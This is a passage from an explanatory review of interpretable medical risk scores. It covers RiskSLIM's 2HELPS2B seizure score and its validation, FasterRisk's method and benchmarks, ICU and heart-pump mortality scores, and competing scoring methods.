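The doctors later wanted a score that was quicker to use. Checking whether *any* pattern is faster than 2 Hz, for example, can mean measuring several patterns. Ustun and Rudin solved the problem again with 20 more constraints. The score could have at most four variables, an earlier seizure could not lower the risk, and the score could not mix measurements of one specific pattern with measurements of any pattern.

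RiskSLIM found a certified optimal score in under 20 minutes. The score had an AUC of 0.801 and a calibration error of 2.5%, and it required the EEG reader to look for only three patterns. Rounding methods that met every constraint reached an AUC of at most 0.745. An unrestricted regression with 26 to 29 coefficients reached about 0.845.

The rival scores' problem was mostly their choice of variables. Even a regression with unrounded coefficients had an AUC of only 0.742 when limited to four variables. Allowing RiskSLIM a fifth variable raised its AUC to 0.816, but this meant checking for fast patterns again, and the doctors judged the gain too small. Researchers went on to test the original six-item score in hospitals.

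### Against a neural network

The benchmark for RiskSLIM contained no black-box model. In *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared RiskSLIM with a black-box model (a five-layer neural network) and an elastic net regression. They used 7,716 recordings of at least 24 hours from the same three hospitals, with 39 variables. They trained the models on 60% of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

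RiskSLIM produced the same items, points and intercept as in 2017. This suggests the score is stable, although most of the recordings were not new.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Share of patients labelled low-risk | Low-risk patients without a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.85 | 2.8% | 38% | 97% |
| Elastic net | 0.84 | 2.1% | 31% | 97% |
| 2HELPS2B | 0.83 | 2.3% | 43% | 97% |

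The differences in AUC between 2HELPS2B and the other models were statistically significant but small. Struck and colleagues argue for 2HELPS2B partly because it identified the most low-risk patients, meaning those with a predicted risk below 5% (a 2HELPS2B score of 0). That advantage may depend on the cut-off, because the network might label as many patients low-risk if its cut-off were slightly above 5%.

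They also simulated a one-hour screening EEG. They used survival curves from other patients to estimate which patterns a reader would have seen in the first hour, and adjusted the seizure rates to 48 hours of monitoring. The AUCs fell to 0.82 for both the network and the elastic net, and to 0.81 for 2HELPS2B.

This is good evidence for Rudin's view, but only for black boxes given variables that people have already extracted from the raw data. Trained people had turned each EEG recording into a few dozen variables, and the network received the same variables as the other models, not the recording itself. Once experts have done that work, a complex model may add little. Struck and colleagues expect further gains to come from new variables, possibly including automated readings of the EEG.

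### The 2020 validation

The 2020 study tested the score on 2,111 adults at six centres, five in the United States and one in Brussels. None of them were in the original data, though Emory took part in both studies and Massachusetts General Hospital supplied almost half of the new patients. All had at least 12 hours of EEG, and 22.3% had a seizure.

When Struck and colleagues scored the whole recordings, the AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error 4.0%, within their target of 5%.

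| Points | Risk from the formula | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |

The seizure rate was much higher than in 2017, but the risk at each score hardly changed. The formula again underestimated the risk at 2 points.

For the more useful test, Struck and colleagues calculated the score from the first hour alone and checked who had a seizure later. They left out patients who had a seizure during that hour, since those patients clearly needed more monitoring. The calibration error was 4.2%. Two of the hospitals had recorded the exact time of each first seizure, so the researchers could also estimate how quickly the risk declined as monitoring continued without one. They found when the remaining risk within 72 hours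 fell below 5% and rounded those times up to convenient lengths.

| Points in the first hour | Risk of a later seizure | Advised monitoring | Risk remaining after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

If the score rises to 2 or more during the first 12 hours, monitoring should continue for at least 24. To get the remaining risk below 2%, a hospital would need to monitor the three groups for about 3, 29 and 30 hours. The risk estimate for the highest group is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 8.6%.

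Struck and colleagues call the remaining risk a "false negative rate", which could mislead. It is the share of patients in a group who will have a seizure after monitoring stops, not the share of seizures that doctors will miss. Based on the study's rates, about 18 of the roughly 173 patients with a later seizure had 0 points in the first hour, so stopping their monitoring then would miss those seizures. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the hospital could do with the equipment.

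The first-hour results also cover only 1,501 of the 2,111 patients. Seizures in the first hour cannot account for all 610 missing patients, because only 471 patients had a seizure at any time.

### Who can use the score, and on whom

The 2020 study excluded children, people in hospital for planned epilepsy monitoring, and patients having an EEG to assess their prognosis after cardiac arrest. Its monitoring advice does not apply to EEGs done for purposes other than finding seizures, such as watching for poor blood supply to the brain. Struck and colleagues also recommend keeping sedation as low as possible during the screening hour. They consider selection bias the study's main limitation, because every patient's doctor had already ordered a long EEG.

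Adding up the points takes seconds, but someone first has to recognise the patterns. The readers who supplied the 2017 data had completed a training module and passed an exam in the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's standard terminology. Anyone can see how 2HELPS2B combines the findings, but an expert still has to judge whether a wave is "sharp" or a pattern "lateralized".

The way an item is defined can also change a patient's score. In the 2020 study, the item for fast patterns excluded generalized rhythmic delta activity, a pattern of slow waves on both sides of the brain. MDCalc's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator, words the item as "any periodic or rhythmic pattern". A patient whose only finding is this activity at more than 2 Hz would get 0 points under the 2020 definition, which means one hour of monitoring, but 1 point from the calculator, which means 12 hours.

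### Shorter and simpler recordings

Many hospitals have no continuous EEG, so several groups have tested the score on recordings that are easier to obtain. Kalkach-Aparicio and colleagues used a rapid EEG device that non-specialists can set up in about five minutes, though an expert still read the recordings. According to the review *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, their study had 240 patients, and the score's AUC was 0.85 on rapid EEG and 0.89 on conventional EEG in a matched group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among patients with 0 points, 2.1% had a seizure after rapid EEG and 1.6% after conventional EEG.

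Hsiao and colleagues applied the score to routine EEGs, mostly 20 to 30 minutes long, from a medical intensive care unit in Taiwan. They excluded recordings that already showed a seizure, which left 644. The score predicted seizures within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.881. No patient with 0 points had a seizure in that time, compared with 12% of patients with 1 point and all five patients with 4 or more.

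The outcome here was easier to predict than in studies with continuous EEG, which may explain why the results look better. The hospital had no continuous EEG, so most of the seizures its staff recorded were convulsions, and silent ones could have gone unnoticed. In 79 of the 86 cases with a seizure after the EEG, there had also been an earlier seizure, which adds a point to the score. Much of the score's success here may come from the fact that patients who have had one seizure are likely to have another.

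In October 2026, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues tried the score for a different purpose in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*. They studied 33 patients in Ecuador who remained barely responsive after sedation ended. Four of the nine with at least 2 points showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. Five patients without improvement are far too few to justify using the score for prognosis, and Roosemberg and colleagues do not recommend that use. They also cite a multicentre study by Sato and colleagues that applied the score to short recordings.

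### The claims about money and lives

Kingery reports that after a year of use at the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital, the score had reduced monitoring time per patient by 63.6% and saved $6.1 million. The researchers calculated that it would save $54 million a year if every US hospital used it. Westover says in the article that the score is saving lives and protecting patients' brains.

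The article cites only the 2017 paper and the journal version of RiskSLIM, which describe how the score was built and do not measure savings or deaths. It also says the reduction allowed nearly three times as many patients to be monitored. That figure may have been calculated rather than measured, because at 36.4% of the hours per patient, the same machines could cover 2.7 times as many people. The January 2020 validation, which Struck and Westover also led, lists cost-effectiveness and the effect on patient outcomes as topics for future research.

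A Texas hospital system has since published more modest figures in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025). Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues added the score and its advice to EEG reports, then compared the next four months with the previous two.

| Points | Average monitoring before | Average monitoring after | Advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
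| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a reduction of 22.5%, but the averages in their table give about 15%, or 19% after allowing for the higher scores of the later patients. Doctors still monitored patients with 0 points for 16 times the recommended time. Some doctors had reasons that the score does not cover, such as judging the prognosis after cardiac arrest. The study had no control group and did not measure costs. The comparison excluded patients with seizures, but all 18 such patients in the later period had more than 2 points in the first hour, which is mildly reassuring about safety.

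The claim about lives needs evidence that using the score gets more patients monitored, that the monitoring finds more seizures, and that treating those seizures prevents deaths. The review *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* describes two observational studies, covering over 7 million hospital discharges in total, in which patients who had continuous EEG were less likely to die in hospital. But hospitals that offer continuous EEG may differ from other hospitals in many other ways.

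A randomised trial in Switzerland, described in *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, avoided that problem. It assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two routine 20-minute EEGs. Continuous EEG detected more seizures and related patterns, but mortality at six months was similar in both groups. The trial did not test 2HELPS2B, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, its result suggests that hospitals are more likely to be able to shorten monitoring safely than to save many lives by extending it.

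2HELPS2B itself appears not to have been tested in a controlled trial. There is good evidence that its risk estimates are accurate, and some evidence that it saves monitoring time. The $54 million figure is a projection, and nobody has shown that the score saves lives.

### A screening scale for adult ADHD

RiskSLIM's other well-known clinical tool is a six-question screening scale for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in adults, which Berk Ustun and colleagues published in 2017. *Evaluation of the German Version of the Adult Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Self-Report Screening* describes it as a World Health Organization scale. Patients answer the questions themselves, so the scale needs no expert reader.

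The ADHD screening scale had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 4.0%, according to *Effects of a 6 Week Yoga Intervention on Executive Functioning in Women*. Because most adults do not have ADHD, even that low rate produces many false positives, and only 67.3% of the people who screened positive had the condition. The scale can help identify who should have a full assessment, but it cannot replace one.

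## FasterRisk: scores in minutes, without a proof of optimality (2022 to 2026)

RiskSLIM can prove that a score is the best within its limits, but the proof can take hours, and on large datasets the solver may not finish. Jiachang Liu and Chudi Zhong, working with Rudin at Duke and other colleagues, developed *FasterRisk* (2022) as a faster alternative. They complain that solvers like RiskSLIM's are slow, scale poorly and require a licence, and they point out that analysts seldom run a method just once. Analysts look at a score, change a constraint and try again, which is impractical if every attempt takes hours. FasterRisk gives up the proof and returns a collection of scores in under five minutes.

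### From fractional coefficients to whole points

FasterRisk minimises the same logistic loss as RiskSLIM, with a cap on the number of variables and points that usually run from −5 to 5. The formula for the risk has one addition:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−s / m))

As before, s is the person's points plus a whole-number intercept. The *multiplier*, m, is a positive number that FasterRisk sets using the data. In RiskSLIM it is always 1. Users don't have to divide by m, because the table of risks printed with the score already accounts for it.

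FasterRisk first uses a beam search to find models with fractional coefficients. It starts from an empty model, estimates how much each variable would lower the loss, and refits the ten most promising one-variable models. It then extends each of those by a second variable in ten ways, keeps the best ten of the resulting models, and continues until it reaches the size limit. One of the test datasets, on loan defaults, has 1,917 yes-or-no variables and so about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of five, but the beam search fully refits at most 410 models. It relies on the assumption that one of the best five-variable models contains one of the best four-variable models, and so on down, which is plausible for most data but not guaranteed.

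Next, FasterRisk builds a pool of alternatives that each differ from the best model in one variable. For each variable in the best model, it tries up to 50 replacements, refits the coefficients each time, and keeps any model whose loss is at most 30% higher.

The last step turns each model's coefficients into whole numbers. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with six coefficients from a lasso regression. Multiplying them all by 3.45 raises the largest to 5, the top of the permitted range:

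| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Plain rounding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 3.45, then rounded | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Those points divided by 3.45 | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Plain rounding drops three variables and gives the other three equal coefficients. Scaling first keeps all six and barely changes the larger coefficients (bottom row), but it nearly doubles the smallest, so a different multiplier might do better. FasterRisk tries 20 evenly spaced multipliers, from 1 to the one that makes the largest coefficient 5, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. For each multiplier, it rounds one coefficient at a time, as RiskSLIM's sequential rounding does, but compares the options using a sum of squares that is faster to calculate than the logistic loss.

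Developers of medical scores have long scaled coefficients by a multiplier before rounding them. In RiskSLIM's benchmark, this badly distorted the predicted risks because the scores were not divided by the multiplier afterwards to reverse the scaling.

### What a point is worth now

This published FasterRisk score estimates the probability that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients who had a biopsy:

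| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |

A total of 2 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 3 means 57.6%. The extra point raises the odds from 1 to 0.576 / 0.424, or 1.36. Since one point multiplies the odds by exp(1/m), m is 1 / log 1.36, or about 3.3. In any RiskSLIM score, a point multiplies the odds by 2.7, so the risks that this score can predict are much closer together.

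The printed table ends with "≥ 5" points and a risk of 71.4%, which is correct only for exactly 5 points. A 65-year-old with an irregular, spiculated lesion has 9 points, and the formula gives her a risk of just under 90%, which a doctor relying on the table would underestimate.

On the census data, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk chose the same five items for predicting an income over $50,000, so their scores can be compared directly. RiskSLIM gives 3 points for being married, which multiplies the odds by 20. FasterRisk gives 4 points with a multiplier of about 1.6, which multiplies the odds by 12. For the married 45-year-old graduate without capital gains, the predicted risk is 73.1% with RiskSLIM and 65.0% with FasterRisk, a figure RiskSLIM could not have produced with any range of points.

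### What the rounding bound covers

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much their rounding can increase the loss, added up over all n cases:

increase ≤ √(n × Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ × xᵢⱼ)² × uⱼ × (1 − uⱼ))

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j for case i, uⱼ is the fractional part of coefficient j before rounding, and lᵢ limits how fast the loss for case i can change during rounding. A coefficient of exactly 2 contributes nothing to the bound, and one of 2.5 contributes the most. With a multiplier m, FasterRisk divides the data by m, which shrinks every xᵢⱼ and so tightens the bound.

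Suppose every patient has two of the items, the coefficients of those items and the intercept all end in .5, and every l is 0.5. The bound allows the loss to increase by 0.43 per patient when m is 1, and by 0.13 when m is 3.3. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 per patient, so without a multiplier (m = 1) the guarantee would be nearly useless in this example.

The theorem compares the final score with the fractional model that FasterRisk rounded, not with the best possible score. The bound holds even if the beam search missed a better set of variables, so it can't be used to detect such a miss. If a FasterRisk score is disappointing, the analyst therefore can't rule out a failed search, whereas a RiskSLIM certificate would rule one out.

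The paper also corrects Yann Chevaleyre and colleagues' earlier guarantee for rounding coefficients one by one. Their proof showed that each case has a safe direction in which to round a coefficient, but that direction may be up for one case and down for another.

### The race against RiskSLIM

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets with five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four fifths of the cases and testing on the rest. They limited RiskSLIM to 15 minutes per score. The table covers the six datasets in the main comparison. COMPAS here means the arrest records that ProPublica journalists collected to examine the proprietary model of that name, and FICO is the loan data.

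| Dataset | Cases | Candidate variables | Largest score RiskSLIM finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 961 | 14 | 10 variables |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 113 | 7 |
| Income | 32,561 | 36 | 4 |
| Telemarketing | 41,188 | 55 | 3 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 134 | 2 |
| FICO | 10,459 | 1,917 | 1 |

The number of cases has little effect on when RiskSLIM times out, which fits its design. COMPAS has the second-fewest cases but caused the second-earliest time-out. The time-outs come from having many strongly correlated variables. For COMPAS and FICO, Liu and colleagues created a yes-or-no variable for every value of each measurement in the data, such as "at most 2 prior offences" and "at most 3".

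FasterRisk had the highest AUC on all six datasets, with a wide margin on COMPAS and FICO and a much smaller one on the other four. Its best five-variable telemarketing score had a test AUC of 0.770 on one fold, while RiskSLIM averaged 0.760 in its own benchmark. The mammogram score above had an AUC of 0.853, compared with RiskSLIM's average of 0.843. These comparisons are rough because the splits differ and the mammogram fold had only about 190 patients. Calibration was similar, and on the larger datasets both methods' predicted risks were close to the observed rates.

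FasterRisk's advantage may come from a better search or from the multiplier, which gives it more scores to choose from. RiskSLIM's score for the mammogram data is a certified optimum, so any lower training loss there must come from the multiplier. Liu and colleagues also switched off one part of FasterRisk at a time. They reported that the multiplier was particularly helpful on seven of the nine datasets, all but mushrooms and spam, while the beam search and the pool were each particularly helpful on three.

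Those are also the two datasets on which RiskSLIM caught up when it had four days instead of 15 minutes. On the other seven, FasterRisk still had the lower loss. This suggests that most of its lasting advantage in accuracy comes from the multiplier, while the beam search mainly saves time. But the four-day test used only one fold and ten-variable scores, and it didn't include RiskSLIM with the same multipliers, which would have been an informative comparison. Such a run was possible because dividing the data by a fixed m gives an ordinary RiskSLIM problem. For a small dataset, it would combine the finer scale with a certificate of optimality.

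### Twelve good scores for one patient

Liu and colleagues print the twelve best mammogram scores from one pool. The scores' training losses differ by only 0.5%, and their test AUCs range from 0.849 to 0.862. The score with the lowest training loss ranked far from the top on new patients, but there were so few patients that the order is mostly noise.

Suppose a 50-year-old woman has an oval lesion with an ill-defined margin, which has no points in any of the twelve scores. Her risk is 22.8% under the best score and 34.6% under another, which replaces "oval shape" with "age 45 or over". The rest fall in between. If her doctor orders biopsies at a risk of 30% or more, the choice of score determines whether she gets one, and the data give almost no reason to prefer one score over another.

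Liu and colleagues present the pool as an advantage because experts can choose the score that best fits their knowledge or treats groups more fairly. That is reasonable when the experts know something the data don't show, such as that hospitals record one item unreliably. Otherwise the choice is arbitrary, and a developer could make it for convenience. Showing a doctor the range of risks across the pool might be more honest than showing one number.

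The pool is also less varied than its size suggests. Two of the twelve mammogram scores just restate others, giving −5 points for being under 30 instead of 5 for being at least 30, or −2 instead of 2. Ten of the twelve best scores for reoffending in the Netherlands differ only in the exact cut-off for age at the first criminal case, which is always about 23.

Some of these scores are also hard to read. The Dutch score has an item that applies to people with at most 10 previous cases *or* more than 20. Someone with 4 cases gets −3 points from this item and −5 from another for having at most 20. Liu and colleagues show how to rewrite the two items as three separate ranges, which is clearer but makes the card longer. A score with five yes-or-no variables can use fewer than five facts about a person. The five-item COMPAS score, for example, uses only age and the number of prior offences.

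### Deaths in intensive care

Intensive care is a natural test for FasterRisk because intensive care units already use point scores. Zhu, Tian and colleagues, including Rudin, extended the method in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023). Their version, GroupFasterRisk, limits both the number of measurements, such as heart rate, and the number of cut-offs. It can also require the risk to rise steadily with a measurement, so that noise in the data doesn't produce a dip that makes no medical sense.

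They trained it to predict death in hospital, using data from 30,238 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They tested the scores on patients treated at other US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The existing scores were SAPS II, OASIS and APACHE IVa.

| Score | Measurements | AUC, Boston | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
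| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not calculable | 0.873 |

GroupFasterRisk beat SAPS II, which uses rounded regression coefficients, by 0.041 in Boston but by only 0.015 elsewhere, where the test was fairer. In Boston, SAPS II also predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, while the 15-measurement score was almost exactly right. But Zhu and colleagues used SAPS II's original risks from 1993, and refitting them to recent patients would probably have closed much of the calibration gap.

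The results were closer for particular illnesses. Among heart failure patients outside Boston, SAPS II had a slightly higher AUC (0.770) than the 15-measurement score (0.766).

Random forests had the highest AUC in Zhu and colleagues' Boston tests, although they describe their scores as on par with black boxes. The random forests needed about a million parameters, while the largest GroupFasterRisk score had 82. In the paper's summary, Zhu and colleagues also claim APACHE-like accuracy with at most a third of the parameters. Their table lists 80 parameters for the 40-measurement score and at least 142 for APACHE, so the claim holds for measurements but not for parameters.

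These scores are less readable than 2HELPS2B. The 15-measurement card has several ranges for most measurements, and totals go above 100. Anyone can check how a prediction was calculated, but few people would memorise the card. Training took up to two hours on a laptop.

### A heart-pump score from outside the lab

In September 2026, Mahesh, Du and colleagues, in *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, used FasterRisk to predict death within 90 days of receiving a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump for a failing heart. They had 20,914 patients from a US registry, of whom 2,221 died in that time. Items include age, earlier heart surgery, other surgery during the same operation, and prior support from a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Totals run from 0 to 12, and

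risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − 9) / 2.734))

so the multiplier is 2.734 and the predicted risk ranges from 3.6% to 75%. The AUC was 0.69 on the training data and 0.67 on the fifth of patients set aside for testing. The score can help when counselling patients, but it is too weak to decide who gets a pump.

Mahesh and colleagues discarded variables that failed tests of statistical significance before running FasterRisk. The lab's methods were meant to replace this traditional kind of manual selection, which could have removed variables that are useful only in combination with others.

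### Rival methods

Researchers outside the lab have proposed several alternatives since 2025, and most of the available comparisons come from people testing their own method. Comparisons often include AutoScore, a 2020 program that ranks variables, divides them into ranges and derives points from a regression. Liu and colleagues found AutoScore less accurate than FasterRisk, and so poor on some datasets that they moved its results to an appendix.

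Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, also beat AutoScore. Their method adds up many simple threshold rules, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and merges the duplicates. On four yes-or-no outcomes, its AUCs were significantly higher than AutoScore's, with 17 rules on average instead of 41. They did not test FasterRisk, and the points on their example card are decimals such as 0.3 and 1.6. Their results are still useful evidence of how much AUC is lost by using a point score. XGBoost, a popular black-box model, had higher AUCs than their scores on all four outcomes, by 0.003 to 0.025, with the largest gap on the FICO loan data.

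*SHAPoint* (2025) reports that its method trained in 5 seconds on data from 70,000 patients with 11 variables, while FasterRisk took 265 seconds when it also had to choose the cut-offs.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*. They argue that adding terms such as +5 and −3 under time pressure makes mistakes more likely, and that a bedside score should be a checklist with one point per item. This objection applies particularly to FasterRisk, because its multiplier encourages larger points. In their method, AgentScore, a language model proposes items and a fixed procedure tests them on patient data. They report that AgentScore matched or beat existing integer-score and checklist methods on eight clinical tasks.

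AgentScore can invent items, such as a 15% fall in lung function from a patient's best in five years, whereas FasterRisk must choose from a list prepared in advance. AgentScore's results therefore suggest that good items can make up for crude points, not that the size of the points is unimportant. AgentScore can also give one measurement more weight by using it in several items. Its example checklist for cystic fibrosis has one item for lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value and another for 30%, so a patient at 25% gets 2 points from the same measurement.

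*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) keeps whole-number points but chooses them to maximise net benefit. At a risk threshold p, net benefit is the share of patients correctly flagged minus p / (1 − p) times the share wrongly flagged. At a threshold of 20%, four false alarms cancel out one detected case. The method, a compromise between SLIM and RiskSLIM, learns one set of points shared across several thresholds and a separate intercept for each threshold.

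### Faster proofs

Jiachang Liu has meanwhile returned to proving optimality. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, study models with a cap on the number of variables, including logistic regression. They also use branch and bound, but calculate the lower bounds with much less computation than earlier methods. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods* (2026), adapts this calculation to graphics processors and reports that it runs orders of magnitude faster. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) runs the branch and bound itself on graphics processors.

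This work caps the number of variables but doesn't require whole-number points, so it doesn't replace RiskSLIM. It could supply something FasterRisk's rounding theorem doesn't, which is a limit on how much any other score of the same size could improve on FasterRisk's. Dividing a FasterRisk score's points by its multiplier gives a logistic regression with a few fractional coefficients, so no score can have a lower logistic loss than the best such regression of the same size. If a solver proves that the best five-variable regression has an average loss of at least 0.370, and a five-item FasterRisk score has a loss of 0.374, then no other five-item score can improve on it by more than 0.004, whatever its points and multiplier.
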